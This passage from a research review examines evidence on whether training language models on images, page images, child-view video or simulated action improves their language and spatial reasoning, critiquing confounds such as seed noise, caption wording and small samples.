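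One of the longer problems required a tower of ten blocks, in the order I, D, C, E, G, H, J, K, A, F from top to bottom. The model with pictures put A on F, K on A and so on up to I, completing the tower in 18 actions. It succeeded on all four attempts. In its first attempt, the model with blanks put A on F, I on A and D on I, then stopped. Its six actions were legal, but they produced only one of the nine required placements. Its other attempts also failed. Wu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

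The errors suggest that pictures helped the model continue towards the goal more than they helped it follow the physical rules. In the model with blanks, 823 of the 1,121 legal but unsuccessful plans had fewer actions than the goal required. In the model with pictures, only 231 of 523 were too short. But the model with pictures broke a rule more than twice as often, and many of these errors were attempts to pick up a covered block. That is surprising if the model was using something like a mental picture, because a picture clearly shows when one block is on top of another.

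The comparison of errors is not entirely fair, because the software records only the first error in each response, and a model that stops early has fewer opportunities to break a rule. Still, among responses that either completed the tower or broke a rule, the model with blanks succeeded 49% of the time and the model with pictures 38%. The model with blanks may have scored higher partly because it stopped early on harder problems. Even so, the results do not show that pictures taught the model to track the blocks more accurately.

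The task also doesn't require visual knowledge. The blocks start out separate, so a model can solve every problem by finding the block at the bottom of the goal arrangement and following the written relations upwards. Training on pictures could make a model better at following long procedures like this without giving it a visual representation of a tower.

### What the pictures might have taught

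The October study shows that replacing pictures with blanks changed what the models learned, but not which property of the pictures mattered. Photographs contain spatial relations, but they are also varied and structured, while the blanks repeat the same vector hundreds of times. Exposure to almost any rich pattern might help a model learn to combine information from different parts of a sequence.

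Lee, Han and colleagues (*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026) showed that training on meaningless patterns can improve a language model. They generated grids of 12 by 12 squares in which a small random network repeatedly changed each square according to its neighbours. A language model trained first on 164 million tokens of these grids, with a different rule for each sequence, and then on ordinary text. Its perplexity on text was up to about 6% lower in the main experiments than that of a model that skipped the grids. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts allowed, it scored 36.5% instead of 25.9%. Grounding cannot explain these gains, because the grids did not depict anything.

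The comparison with Wu and colleagues' models is imperfect because those models never had to predict image patches, whereas Lee and colleagues trained theirs to predict the grid patterns. Training on the grids also improved the prediction of ordinary text, which training on photographs did not. This is some evidence against the idea that the photographs helped only as general practice with patterns. A stronger test would add a third model trained on artificial patterns and a fourth trained on photographs with the wrong captions. If the fourth model improved as much as the one trained with the right captions, the link between words and what they describe could not be the cause.

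*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* looked for a cause inside a model, which Wu and colleagues did not do. The model, Chameleon-7B, was also native, but it learned to predict images as well as text. Removing the direction that separates text from images lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a written test that asks whether a series of steps returns to its starting point, but raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. Removing random directions did not have this effect. Because accuracy fell on one task and rose on the other, it is less likely that the removal merely disrupted the model's processing of text in general.

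They also removed the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, and its accuracy on the test of steps fell by only 2 points. They conclude that multimodal training introduced Chameleon's dependence on the direction. This is weak evidence, because LLaMA-7B was trained separately and might represent the same information along a different direction, which the researchers did not remove. They also report that tracking 8 to 12 non-spatial updates partly depended on the same kind of direction, so it may help models track changes in general.

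Wu and colleagues used the same test of steps. Their 3-billion-parameter model trained with pictures averaged about 4 points ahead of the text-only model during training but finished only about 1 point ahead, at 77.8% against 76.7%. On this test, pictures may have helped the model learn sooner without teaching it anything that text could not. A model can also rely on representations shaped by images for a task without doing the task any better.

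Results for late fusion are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that most of their vision-language models beat the original language models on written spatial problems, but *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) found no such gain for Qwen3-VL-32B.

### One training run at each size

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings can score differently, because training starts from random parameters and usually presents the data in a random order. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls the variation from starting parameters seed noise and the variation from ordering data order noise. It measures each by training several models that differ only in their starting parameters or only in their data order. Wu and colleagues trained only one pair of models at each size, so they could not measure either kind of noise.

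Other studies give a rough idea of how much scores can vary. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary 3-billion-parameter models averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of tests, but differed by up to 1.6 points on a single grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger variation in benchmark scores for 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the data came in the same order and only the starting parameters changed.

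A difference of 4.38 points in an average of 15 tests would be large compared with the half-point variation in the first study, but Wu and colleagues' spatial scores appear to be less stable. On planning with blocks, the model with pictures scored 21.4%, 10.9% and 21.8% at three successive checkpoints, while the model with blanks jumped from 5.9% to 21.0% at the last one. The model with pictures was ahead on this task at 12 of the 13 checkpoints, which is encouraging, but all 13 come from the same two training runs, so they are not independent confirmations.

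The general language tests are another reason for caution, because scores on individual tests can differ by about 4 points in either direction even when pictures have almost no effect on the average. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with pictures scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained without them on a test of social reasoning, but 4.2 points lower on a broad set of difficult reasoning problems.

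The spatial advantage of pictures was also uneven across model sizes. The two 874-million-parameter models both scored 8.30% on planning with blocks, so it is too early to conclude that the advantage grows with model size, even though the anchor gap on image-text examples clearly grows with compute.

Most of the spatial ability in these experiments developed without any visual content. Increasing the active parameters from 874 million to 3 billion raised the spatial average of the models with blanks by 10.8 points, more than twice the gain from pictures.

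Even the largest models are small by current standards. Kimi K2.5 trained on roughly 90 times as many tokens. The 3-billion model with pictures still failed most of the block problems. A larger model might learn more from pictures, or it might learn the same spatial skills from text alone. Repeating the comparison between pictures and blanks with larger models and several runs of each would help distinguish these possibilities.

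## Training models to predict images and pages

Wu and colleagues gave their models photographs but trained them only to predict words. If a caption mentions a red ball, such a model can ignore the grass behind the ball and the shadow under it, because neither makes the caption easier to predict. Training a model to predict the photograph too encourages it to learn about both. But what it learns may stay in the part of the model that processes images and never affect its answers about text.

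### Turning noise into a picture

Tong and colleagues trained a single network with two losses:

L = λ₁L_text + λ₂L_flow

L_text is the usual next-token loss and has a weight λ₁ of 1. L_flow has a weight λ₂ of 3 and comes from flow matching, which trains a model to turn random noise into a picture.

The frozen encoder SigLIP 2 first converts an image into 256 vectors, z₀. Software then mixes them with random noise, ε:

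zₜ = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

Here t is a random number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean image). The model receives the mixture and anything earlier in the sequence, such as a caption, and predicts the direction from the noise to the image. If v is its prediction, the loss is the average of

‖v − (z₀ − ε)‖²

Suppose that one value is 3 in the clean image and −1 in the noise, and that t is 0.25. The mixture is then 0 and the right answer is 4, so a model that predicts 3 has a squared error of 1. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in 25 steps. A separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

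The text loss teaches the model which words follow which and, when a caption comes after an image, which words fit the image. The flow loss teaches it which visual features occur together. When the caption comes first, the flow loss also trains the model to use the words to predict what the image looks like, which models that predict only text are not trained to do. For example, if a noisy patch could belong to a red ball or a blue one, the word "red" identifies which, so training adjusts how the model processes "red" to make the image more predictable.

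The incentive has limits. The model predicts SigLIP 2's vectors, so learning visual details that the encoder discards doesn't lower its loss. Each layer also has separate feed-forward networks for text and images. These networks hold many of the parameters, and the two kinds of token share only the attention mechanism and a few smaller parts. If a video has no captions, the flow loss can change how the model handles text only by changing those shared parts.

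### Video, captions and ordinary text

The earlier result, that video left text prediction intact while captions harmed it, comes from four models, each trained on about 520 billion tokens of web text. One was trained on text alone, and the other three also received about 520 billion tokens of raw video, captioned images, or a mixture of both plus videos labelled by action. On web text, the mixture model did slightly worse than the text-only model and ranked between the video and caption models. On Notes, an in-house collection that differs more from the training text, all three visual models did worse than the text-only model, in the same order, so video was harmless only for text like that used in training.

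To test whether the wording of captions caused the damage, Tong and colleagues used another model to turn 100,000 samples from each source into vectors. They then measured the cosine distance between each source's average and that of the web text:

| Source of captions | Distance from web text |
|---|---|
| Original web captions | 0.196 |
| Shutterstock captions | 0.215 |
| Web images with machine-written captions | 0.286 |

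The more distant captions did more harm to text prediction, especially on Notes. Three sources are too few to establish a trend, but the first and third rows are a useful comparison because they draw on the same collection of images. Changing the words increased the harm, and vision alone cannot explain that increase. The experiment that replaced images with blanks also supports this conclusion, although its models never had to predict an image.

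The remaining effect on text is small, and its direction differed between the two designs tested. In a separate series of runs at 10²¹ operations, an ordinary multimodal model had a slightly better perplexity on web text than a text-only one, at 13.3 compared with 13.6. With a mixture-of-experts design, the multimodal model was slightly worse, at 12.3 compared with 12.0.

The mixture-of-experts design also let the researchers see which parts of the network handled text and which handled images. Most experts specialised in text, with more visual and mixed experts in the later layers. The model used largely the same experts to generate images as to describe them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

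Tong and colleagues measured text ability only by perplexity, and the experiment with blanks showed that perplexity can stay level while a particular skill changes. Their results show that learning to predict pictures does little harm to a model's language ability, but not whether it teaches the model anything it can use without a picture.

### Which skills help which

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* separated the skills that Tong and colleagues had mostly trained together. The experiment on adding text, described earlier, was one of several in which its researchers held one kind of training data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another:

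| Data added | Effect on language | Effect on answering questions about images | Effect on drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (held fixed in no run) | Better | Better |
| Images to describe | Slightly worse | (held fixed in no run) | Better |
| Images to draw | No clear change | No clear change | (held fixed in no run) |

Adding text helped the model predict images even when the images had no captions, so text did more than help the model understand requests. The researchers attribute the small loss in language to the unusual wording of captions, as Tong and colleagues do. The pattern held for three other ways of representing images, including raw pixels.

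Other work suggests that the bottom row is too simple. *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) reports that training a model to transform one image into another can improve its answers on the corresponding visual task. The literature review in *UMM-JEPA* (2026) concludes that the benefit of image generation depends on the task. These gains are on questions about pictures. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* measured language ability with perplexity and 11 tests, mainly of common sense, reading and factual knowledge. These measures could miss a narrow improvement in spatial reasoning.

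### Plain colours and photographs

The same researchers then varied how complicated the images were. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, mostly without captions. These are the changes in text perplexity compared with training on the text alone, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Images to predict | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| A single solid colour | −0.211 |
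| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Training on images that don't depict anything improved text prediction the most. Similarly, training on simplified text, with "words" made of one repeated letter, helped the model predict photographs more than training on real web text did.

Grounding does not easily explain this result, since a solid blue square contains no information about the sea. The result resembles the earlier finding that meaningless grid patterns can prepare a model for language. The researchers propose that any second task helps somewhat through the shared parts of the network, but that a complicated one also competes for capacity. Their tests of the architecture support this. When text and images shared every parameter, solid colours raised text perplexity by 0.272. Separating the feed-forward networks produced the improvement of 0.211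 instead, but separating the attention mechanism as well reduced it to 0.045.

Captions probably cause most of the harm to language, but perhaps not all of it. Photographs made text prediction slightly worse even though most had no captions. Video also made it slightly worse, though it did not in Tong and colleagues' study, which used different videos and about ten times as much training text. The differences are tiny, and the researchers used the same random seed for every run, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

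### Introducing images late

If a model learns language first, it may rely on language even when it is given an image. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* calls this "vision laziness". The researchers started with models trained on zero to 800 billion tokens of text, then trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half images. The part of the network reserved for images started from random parameters every time.

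The more text a model had already been trained on, the weaker the activations in its image network. When it described a picture, the words it generated also had lower attention to the image. This is consistent with late-fusion models guessing answers from the wording of a question, but it is only a correlation. Weak activations can still carry useful information, and the researchers did not test whether strengthening them would improve the answers.

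In a related experiment, the researchers fixed total training at a trillion tokens and delayed the images by up to 800 billion tokens. Visual scores fell steeply as the delay grew, but the number of image tokens also fell, from 500 billion to 100 billion, so the drop can't be attributed to the delay alone.

A larger check removed this problem. The researchers trained models with 13.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion processed any one token, on two trillion tokens. One model received images throughout, while another received the same number of image tokens in the last 40% of training. The scores, along with those of a third model that had more text and fewer images to draw, were:

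| Training | Language accuracy | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Images throughout | 52.86% | 41.42% |
| Images late | 51.78% | 40.66% |
| Images throughout, with more text and less drawing | 54.31% | 43.08% |

Introducing images early was also better for language, as in Kimi Team's experiment on the timing of images. The third model spent 70% of its training on text and 5% on drawing, compared with 50% and 25% for the first. It followed drawing instructions slightly better with a fifth of the drawing training. Its better language score is less surprising, because it had 400 billion more tokens of text. None of these models trained on text alone, so the check shows how best to combine text and images but not whether the combination improves language.

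### Facts learned only by drawing

Training models to draw had a neutral effect on broad tests, but this could hide the transfer of particular concepts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* looked for such transfer using about a million rendered scenes of simple solids. Each scene came with questions about the picture and with captions, which served both as descriptions to write and as instructions for drawing.

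The researchers could then remove a concept from one skill and leave it in the other. For instance, one model learned to draw yellow objects but never saw "yellow" in a description or question during its training on understanding. These are the results when they tested the missing skill:

| Concept | From drawing to answering | From answering to drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | No transfer | No transfer |
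| Spatial relation and size | Almost none | Some |
| Number of objects | Slight | Some |

A model could draw a yellow cube on request but could not say that a cube in front of it was yellow. The researchers had removed every example in which "yellow" was the correct answer, so the model had never practised giving it. When they restored those examples, models that had drawn a colour or shape learned to name it faster than models that had never encountered it, with accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher on average over the retraining.

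*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that bears more directly on text, because its questions came without pictures. The researchers invented 350 facts, such as the jersey number of a fictional person called Arvenbrock, and showed them to three existing models only in images the models had to draw. The prompts mentioned the jersey but not the number. The researchers then asked the models in words what the number was.

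The models could not put into words most of what they could draw. SenseNova-U1 drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it in text. Its only clear success in text was identifying the larger of two fictional countries, where it scored 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is modest evidence because the test had only 50 questions.

The researchers next gave the models linked examples for half of the facts, in which a model answered a question by drawing the object, examining the drawing and stating the answer. They tested the other half, which the models had still met only in images. The table shows average scores, with chance at about 16%:

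| Model | Draws the fact | Answers in text | Answers in text after linked examples | Draws first, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.43% | 8.86% | 17.14% | 20.57% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.00% | 14.57% | 26.86% | 41.14% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.14% | 20.00% | 28.57% | 34.86% |

Some gains were much larger than the averages. SenseNova-U1's score on the shapes of fictional badges rose from 20%, which is chance, to 84%. It could have learned those shapes only from pictures, so this is good evidence that predicting images can add to what a model knows in words. Ordinary written questions and answers about the first half of the facts worked almost as well for SenseNova-U1, but not for GLM-Omni. When the researchers stopped rewarding GLM-Omni for the drawings inside the linked examples, its average fell to 13.71%.

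None of the models could state a jersey number directly even after this training. When allowed to draw the jersey first, GLM-Omni got 36% right. This result is among the closest so far to Barsalou's account, in which a person answers a question by simulating the scene and inspecting it. But the researchers had trained the models to follow exactly this procedure, and the models drew an actual image and then read it.

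### Scientific pages as images

Language models might also learn from images of document pages. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained existing models on the same scientific documents, giving some models text and others page images. The text, which software had extracted from the pages, came to about 80 billion tokens. The images, with blank areas removed, came to about 20 billion visual tokens. Both groups also trained on about 100 billion tokens of other text and then received the same fine-tuning.

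A model reading a page image had to predict the vector for the next patch. Instead of turning noise into an image, it had to pick out the right vector from others in the same batch. If its prediction has a cosine similarity of s₁ with the right vector and sⱼ with each candidate j, the loss is

−log [exp(s₁/0.07) / Σ exp(sⱼ/0.07)]

If there are two candidates, and the right one has a similarity of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8, the model assigns the right one a probability of 0.81, and the loss is 0.21. Dividing the similarities by 0.07 magnifies small differences between them, so the model has to distinguish patches that look much alike.

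The researchers then tested the models on questions without images. These are the scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions:

| Model | No extra documents | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.84 | 76.24 | 79.29 |
| Qwen 3 | 75.06 | 74.94 | 77.08 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.46 | 30.24 | 33.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.71 | 43.88 | 47.10 |

Training on page images produced better results than training on extracted text for all four models, two of which had been text-only. It also did better on MMLU-Pro, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. *Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence* (2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team, reported gains in mathematics from a related method that hides parts of a page.

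The result for Qwen 3.5 is less impressive when compared with the first column. Training on page images raised its score by 1.45 points, while training on extracted text lowered it by 1.60, so about half of the gap between the two comes from harm done by the text. The study also didn't train a model on the other 100 billion tokens of text without the scientific documents, and that text could have produced some of the improvement credited to the page images. The gains grew as training on the images continued, but so did the amount of ordinary text.

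Even if the page images caused the gain, they may have helped only because they preserved information that the extraction software lost. Software can scramble an equation, flatten a table or drop a diagram. Zhang and colleagues divided their test material by the share of figures, equations and tables in it. The two methods tied on material that was mostly text, and the advantage of page images grew with the amount of visual structure. If training on page images had improved the models' understanding of words in general, it should have helped with the mostly textual material too.

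This evidence is indirect, because the breakdown appears to come from tests that included images, not from GPQA Diamond. But another experiment fits the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues added a decoder that made the model reconstruct the page's pixels. Training took about 1.4 times as long, and the GPQA Diamond score was slightly lower (75.44 against 75.95). The exact appearance of the page seems to matter little once the model has the page's structure.

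A page is also an odd source of grounding, because a picture of the printed word "coconut" looks nothing like a coconut, and a model that learns to recognise it has learned about print. Diagrams do resemble what they depict, at least in outline, and the layout of an equation can make its logic easier to follow. The gains therefore fit Barsalou's suggestion that people do formal reasoning partly by simulating written notation, but they provide little evidence about concepts of physical things. A simpler explanation is that the text-trained models did worse because their text was poorly transcribed. Researchers could test this by giving those models accurate equations, intact tables and full descriptions of the figures, then checking whether page images still have an advantage.

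## Learning words from child-sized data

Children hear under 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), while large language models train on trillions. Adding images to hundreds of billions of tokens of text barely changed general language ability, but that much text may already teach most of what images could. A learner with little text has more left to learn from images. Vision can't be necessary, since blind children learn language too, but it could make learning faster.

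### What one sight can replace

Suppose a learner doesn't know what a papaya looks like, and it could have any of eight shapes, four colours and four sizes, all equally likely. That makes 128 combinations, and seeing one papaya while someone names it is enough to identify the right one. A written sentence such as "the papaya was as long as her forearm" might rule out only half of the remaining combinations, so the learner would need seven such sentences, because 2⁷ is 128. If one mention of papayas in ten describes their appearance, that takes about 70 mentions. A model that reads trillions of words will easily find that many, but a child may not hear the word 70 times.

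The saving depends on knowing which thing the speaker is naming. If the papaya is next to a spoon, the word could refer to either. One solution is cross-situational learning, in which the learner tracks what is in view each time it hears a word. If the papaya is next to a spoon the first time and a knife the second, only the papaya is there both times.

Sight should help much less with grammar. A photograph of dogs near a tree can show what "dogs" refers to, but it doesn't show why English speakers say "the dogs near the tree are barking" rather than "is barking". That rule is about how words relate to one another, and a learner can find it in text.

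### Learning names from one child's view

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cross-situational learning works on real experience. A boy had worn a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of his waking life, which gave them 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained their model much as CLIP is trained, making the vectors of a frame and an utterance more similar if the two occurred together and less similar if they did not.

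In the main test, the model received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four frames of the boy's own video. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. The child's-view model scored only 34.7% on photographs of unfamiliar objects against a white background, across 64 categories.

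Learning words from everyday speech is less efficient than the papaya example suggests. Vong and colleagues estimated that one correctly labelled frame was worth at least seven natural utterances. Their model also associated "hand" with sand, because people mostly talked about the boy's hands when he was playing in it.

The main limitation was that all the data came from one child. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026), used speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of recordings from three children, including the same boy. Models trained on each child's recordings scored 51%, 49% and 43% on new footage from that child, this time across 41 categories. The lowest score came from a child whose parents often talked about things out of view. On photographs of unfamiliar objects, the models for two of the children scored 28% and 30%, not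 far above chance.

More data of the same kind helped modestly. A similar model trained on machine transcripts of the original 61 hours scored 56.9% on the original 22 categories. Adding the rest of the boy's recordings raised this to 63.2%.

Both studies mainly tested nouns for visible things. The models learned from still frames, which makes verbs harder. They went over the same data many times but lacked some of a child's advantages. They had to search the whole frame because, as *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* points out, a head camera records what is in view but not what the infant is attending to. The paper describes an eye-tracking study in which infants who heard the name of a toy tended to look at a single object instead of exploring many.

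These experiments show that a model can learn many names from very little data through simple associations. They don't show whether knowing the names improves the rest of the model's language, because the tests use pictures and can't be given to a text-only model for comparison.

### Images in place of surrounding words

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, compared what small models knew about words when no picture was present. They varied the training data from 4,300 captioned images to 2.1 million, or from about 64,000 words to 32 million. They also varied how much a model could learn from words that occur together. Given a photograph captioned "a dog chases a ball", the main types of model received different material:

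- Text-only models read the caption without the photograph.
- Full-caption models received the photograph and the whole caption.
- Single-word models received the photograph with "dog", "chases" and the other words as separate labels, so they never learned which words occur together.

With little data, the single-word models came closer than the text-only models to human ratings of how related two words are. They were also better at predicting the features of what a word names, such as that apples are edible. At the largest data size, the text-only models matched or beat them on both tests. The single-word models were worse at recognising relations such as opposites, and at telling nouns from verbs and other parts of speech. On parts of speech, they barely beat a model that used only word frequency.

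The single-word models were trained with pictures but without the surrounding words, so their success shows that pictures can replace some of the information in text, but not that they add to it. The full-caption models were a test of whether pictures add anything, and the benefit was small at best. One kind, which predicted each word from the image and the words before it, produced almost the same word-similarity scores as a text-only model. Another kind, trained like CLIP, did worse with full captions than with single words. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that current training methods fail to combine the two sources of information.

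Pictures helped most with concrete words, as theories of grounded cognition would predict. On a test of verbs, the single-word models did worse than the text-only ones, probably because a photograph shows little of an action.

The benefit of vision disappeared by 32 million words. A child would hear that many in about 5 to 16 years, based on an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year cited by Vong and colleagues. But the text-only models were trained on captions, which describe visible things far more often than ordinary conversation does. Vision might keep its advantage for longer over a model trained on transcripts of everyday speech.

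### Adding images to a child's worth of text

Amariucai and Warstadt (2024), in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, tested language ability more broadly. They trained models from scratch on 10 million or 100 million words from Wikipedia, combined with up to 4 million images. To avoid the harm that captions can do, they used longer passages as well as captions and continued to train on plain text throughout. Their grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The other scores are averages over tests of language understanding:

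| Images | Grammar, 10M words | Grammar, 100M words | Understanding, 10M words | Understanding, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.96 | 71.32 | 65.49 | 70.42 |
| 40,000 | 63.98 | 70.45 | 64.68 | 69.24 |
| 400,000 | 63.31 | 71.90 | 65.17 | 68.90 |
| 4 million | 64.53 | 70.93 | 65.76 | 69.07 |

Without images, training on ten times as much text raised the grammar score by 7.4 points. Adding images always changed that score by less than one point, and models trained on 100 million words scored slightly lower on understanding with images than without them. Amariucai and Warstadt trained only one model in each condition, so differences this small could be due to chance.

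A more serious problem with treating this as evidence against grounding is that the models had apparently not learned what the words name. When the researchers asked them to match a picture with one of 1,000 labels, they were right 0.1% of the time, which is exactly chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a model would gain if it did learn what words name. Amariucai and Warstadt suggest that a fault in how they scheduled the training tasks may be partly responsible.

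### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. Its results suggest that grammar needs little help from vision. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first competition, concludes that the models' near-human scores on the grammar test BLiMP reflect real grammatical knowledge. In 2024 the best text-only model scored 86.1%, within 2.5 points of people. Models did much worse on EWoK, a test of social, physical and spatial knowledge, where the best model scored 58.4% and guessing scores 50%.

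The organisers added a track for models trained on images and text in 2024, and released two baseline models. Three teams submitted eight models, none of which beat the baselines, so nobody won. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports only one entry in 2025. It averaged 49.0 on language tests, while the baselines averaged 55.8 and 54.7. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the end of the separate track, citing too few entries and their failure to beat the baselines. Teams can still use images in the main tracks. According to NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026), a new competition will focus on small vision-language models.

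This record is weaker evidence against vision than it seems, because the unbeaten baselines were also trained on images. In 2024 the better of them averaged 65.2 on the text tests, slightly above the 64.8 of the best text-only baseline. The two models had different designs, so the comparison isn't evidence for vision either. The organisers also acknowledged in 2025 that the image features they supplied may have limited entrants' results.

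*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil, 2025) makes a closer comparison between a model trained on images and text and a text-only counterpart. The multimodal model beat the baselines on BLiMP with 73.84%, but the text-only model scored 74.82%. The multimodal model did better on EWoK and on tracking which objects are in which box. However, its training data also included about 50 million words of captions that the text-only model's did not, and Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the longer image descriptions may have helped. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the images from that of the captions.

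*Looking to Learn* (2025) gives some direct evidence that naming and grammar draw on different information. For each word, its model learned a weight that set how much to rely on the image versus the text. Without explicit instruction, it came to rely more on the image for content words such as nouns and more on the text for function words such as "the".

### Giving words a visual starting point

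Giving a model visual information without any extra text would avoid the problem with captions. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) does this by changing only the model's initial embeddings. The title refers to St Augustine, who described learning to speak by noticing what his elders pointed at when they named things. Wittgenstein objected that pointing helps only a learner who can already divide a scene into objects and properties.

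A language model's embeddings normally start as random numbers. Bylinina collected 563,000 labelled regions of photographs and passed them through a vision model trained without text. For each word, she averaged the vectors of the regions it labelled, rescaled the result, and used it as the word's starting embedding. Words with no pictures started with random embeddings. The language model then trained on about 10 million words of text and no images.

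Bylinina compared nine such models, using three vision models and three vocabulary sizes, with text-only models that had the same vocabularies. All nine did better on a test of object properties, by an average of 1.30 points. After fine-tuning, they also did better on tests of language understanding, by 1.08 points, though she did not investigate why. Grammar scores on BLiMP and overall scores on EWoK hardly changed. When she trained one model and its text-only counterpart three times from different random seeds, the test of object properties was the only one without fine-tuning where scores improved every time.

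She then built a more specific test of colour, material, size and shape, in which a model should, for example, assign a higher probability to "a cucumber is green" than to "a dune is green". The visual starting point raised accuracy by 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points in the three runs. This is good evidence that a small amount of visual information can improve a model's knowledge of how things look, even when its grammar stays the same.

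It is less clear that the pictures of particular objects caused the improvement. Words with pictures tend to be common, and a model learns common words better anyway. After Bylinina adjusted for frequency, pairs in which both nouns had visual embeddings gained 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for other pairs. Even this comparison is imprecise, because 76% of the nouns classed as having no pictures contained word pieces that did have visual embeddings.

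Bylinina also generated pictures for 1,986 concrete words that had none. Software found the right object in the pictures for 1,155 of these words, which then received visual embeddings too, but this brought no further improvement. The result is weak evidence either way, because each generated scene contained about six of the objects, so the words ended up with nearly identical vectors. A better control would start each word with the visual vector of a different word. If that helped as much as the right vectors, the benefit would come from starting with structured numbers rather than from information about what each object looks like.

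After training, the embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with their original values, but their arrangement was partly preserved. The similarities among the words with visual embeddings had a correlation of 0.31 with the similarities among their starting vectors, compared with 0.10 for the same words in the text-only model.

Function words complicate the distinction between naming and grammar. Words such as "the" and "three" appear in picture labels, so they also received visual embeddings, averaged over many scenes. In all three runs, the model became slightly better at filling in hidden function words but changed almost not at all on words that never had visual embeddings. Pictures may therefore carry some information about how people use function words, but that information did not help the model choose the grammatical sentence.

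## Training on action in simulated and physical worlds

Grounded cognition gives action as large a role as perception. A child looks at things, but also picks them up, drops them and sees what happens. A fair test of the theory therefore has to include learners that act, as well as learners that only see pictures.

### What acting adds to watching

Suppose that a household turns on a lamp and a heater together on 45 evenings out of 100, the lamp alone on five, and neither on the other 50. Someone who only watches sees the room get warmer on 90% of the evenings with the lamp on and on none of the others, so the lamp seems to warm the room. Now suppose that a learner sets the lamp by tossing a coin, while the household uses the heater as before. The room gets warmer on about 45% of evenings whether the lamp is on or off. In the notation of causal inference,

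P(warmer | lamp on) = 0.90, but P(warmer | do(lamp on)) = 0.45

where "do" means that the learner set the lamp itself. Watching can also reveal causes, since the five evenings with the lamp alone are a clue, and text is full of reports of what people did and what happened next. But a learner that acts can create the informative cases instead of waiting for them. It can also walk around an object to see the other side.

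Action therefore offers a learner choices, consequences and new views. Most of the training that researchers describe as embodied supplies only some of these.

### One step of robot training

A vision-language-action model is usually a vision-language model trained further on recordings of robots, often controlled by a person. Suppose a recording contains a camera image of a table, the instruction "put the ball in the bowl", and the robot's next movement, 2 cm to the left. Software divides the range of possible movements into small intervals and gives each one a token. The model predicts the movement one part at a time, such as sideways, forwards and grip, with the same loss that late fusion applies to the words of an answer. In this example, training makes the token for 2 cm to the left more likely. The tokens are separate categories, so this loss is no lower for a near miss than for a movement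 in the wrong direction. Some models instead use flow matching, a method also used to generate pictures, to turn noise into a short series of movements.

This step involves less action than it seems to, because the model only predicts what somebody else did. Its predictions aren't carried out, so it never sees the results of its own choices. The loss also does nothing to preserve its ability to answer questions in words.

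### Agents that move and look around

Reinforcement learning in a simulated world lets an agent learn from the consequences of its actions. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow short instructions in a simulated 3D room by choosing among 26 actions, such as moving, turning its gaze and gripping. They tested whether it could combine familiar words in new ways, as anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The agent was trained to lift some objects but only to find others. When it was then told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time.

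The agent's viewpoint mattered more than the 3D world itself. In a harder test, agents learned to put three objects on a bed and to lift seven others, then had to put those seven on the bed:

| World | Success with the seven objects |
|---|---|
| Flat grid, seen whole from above | 40% |
| Flat grid, with the view centred on the agent | 60% |
| 3D room | 63% |

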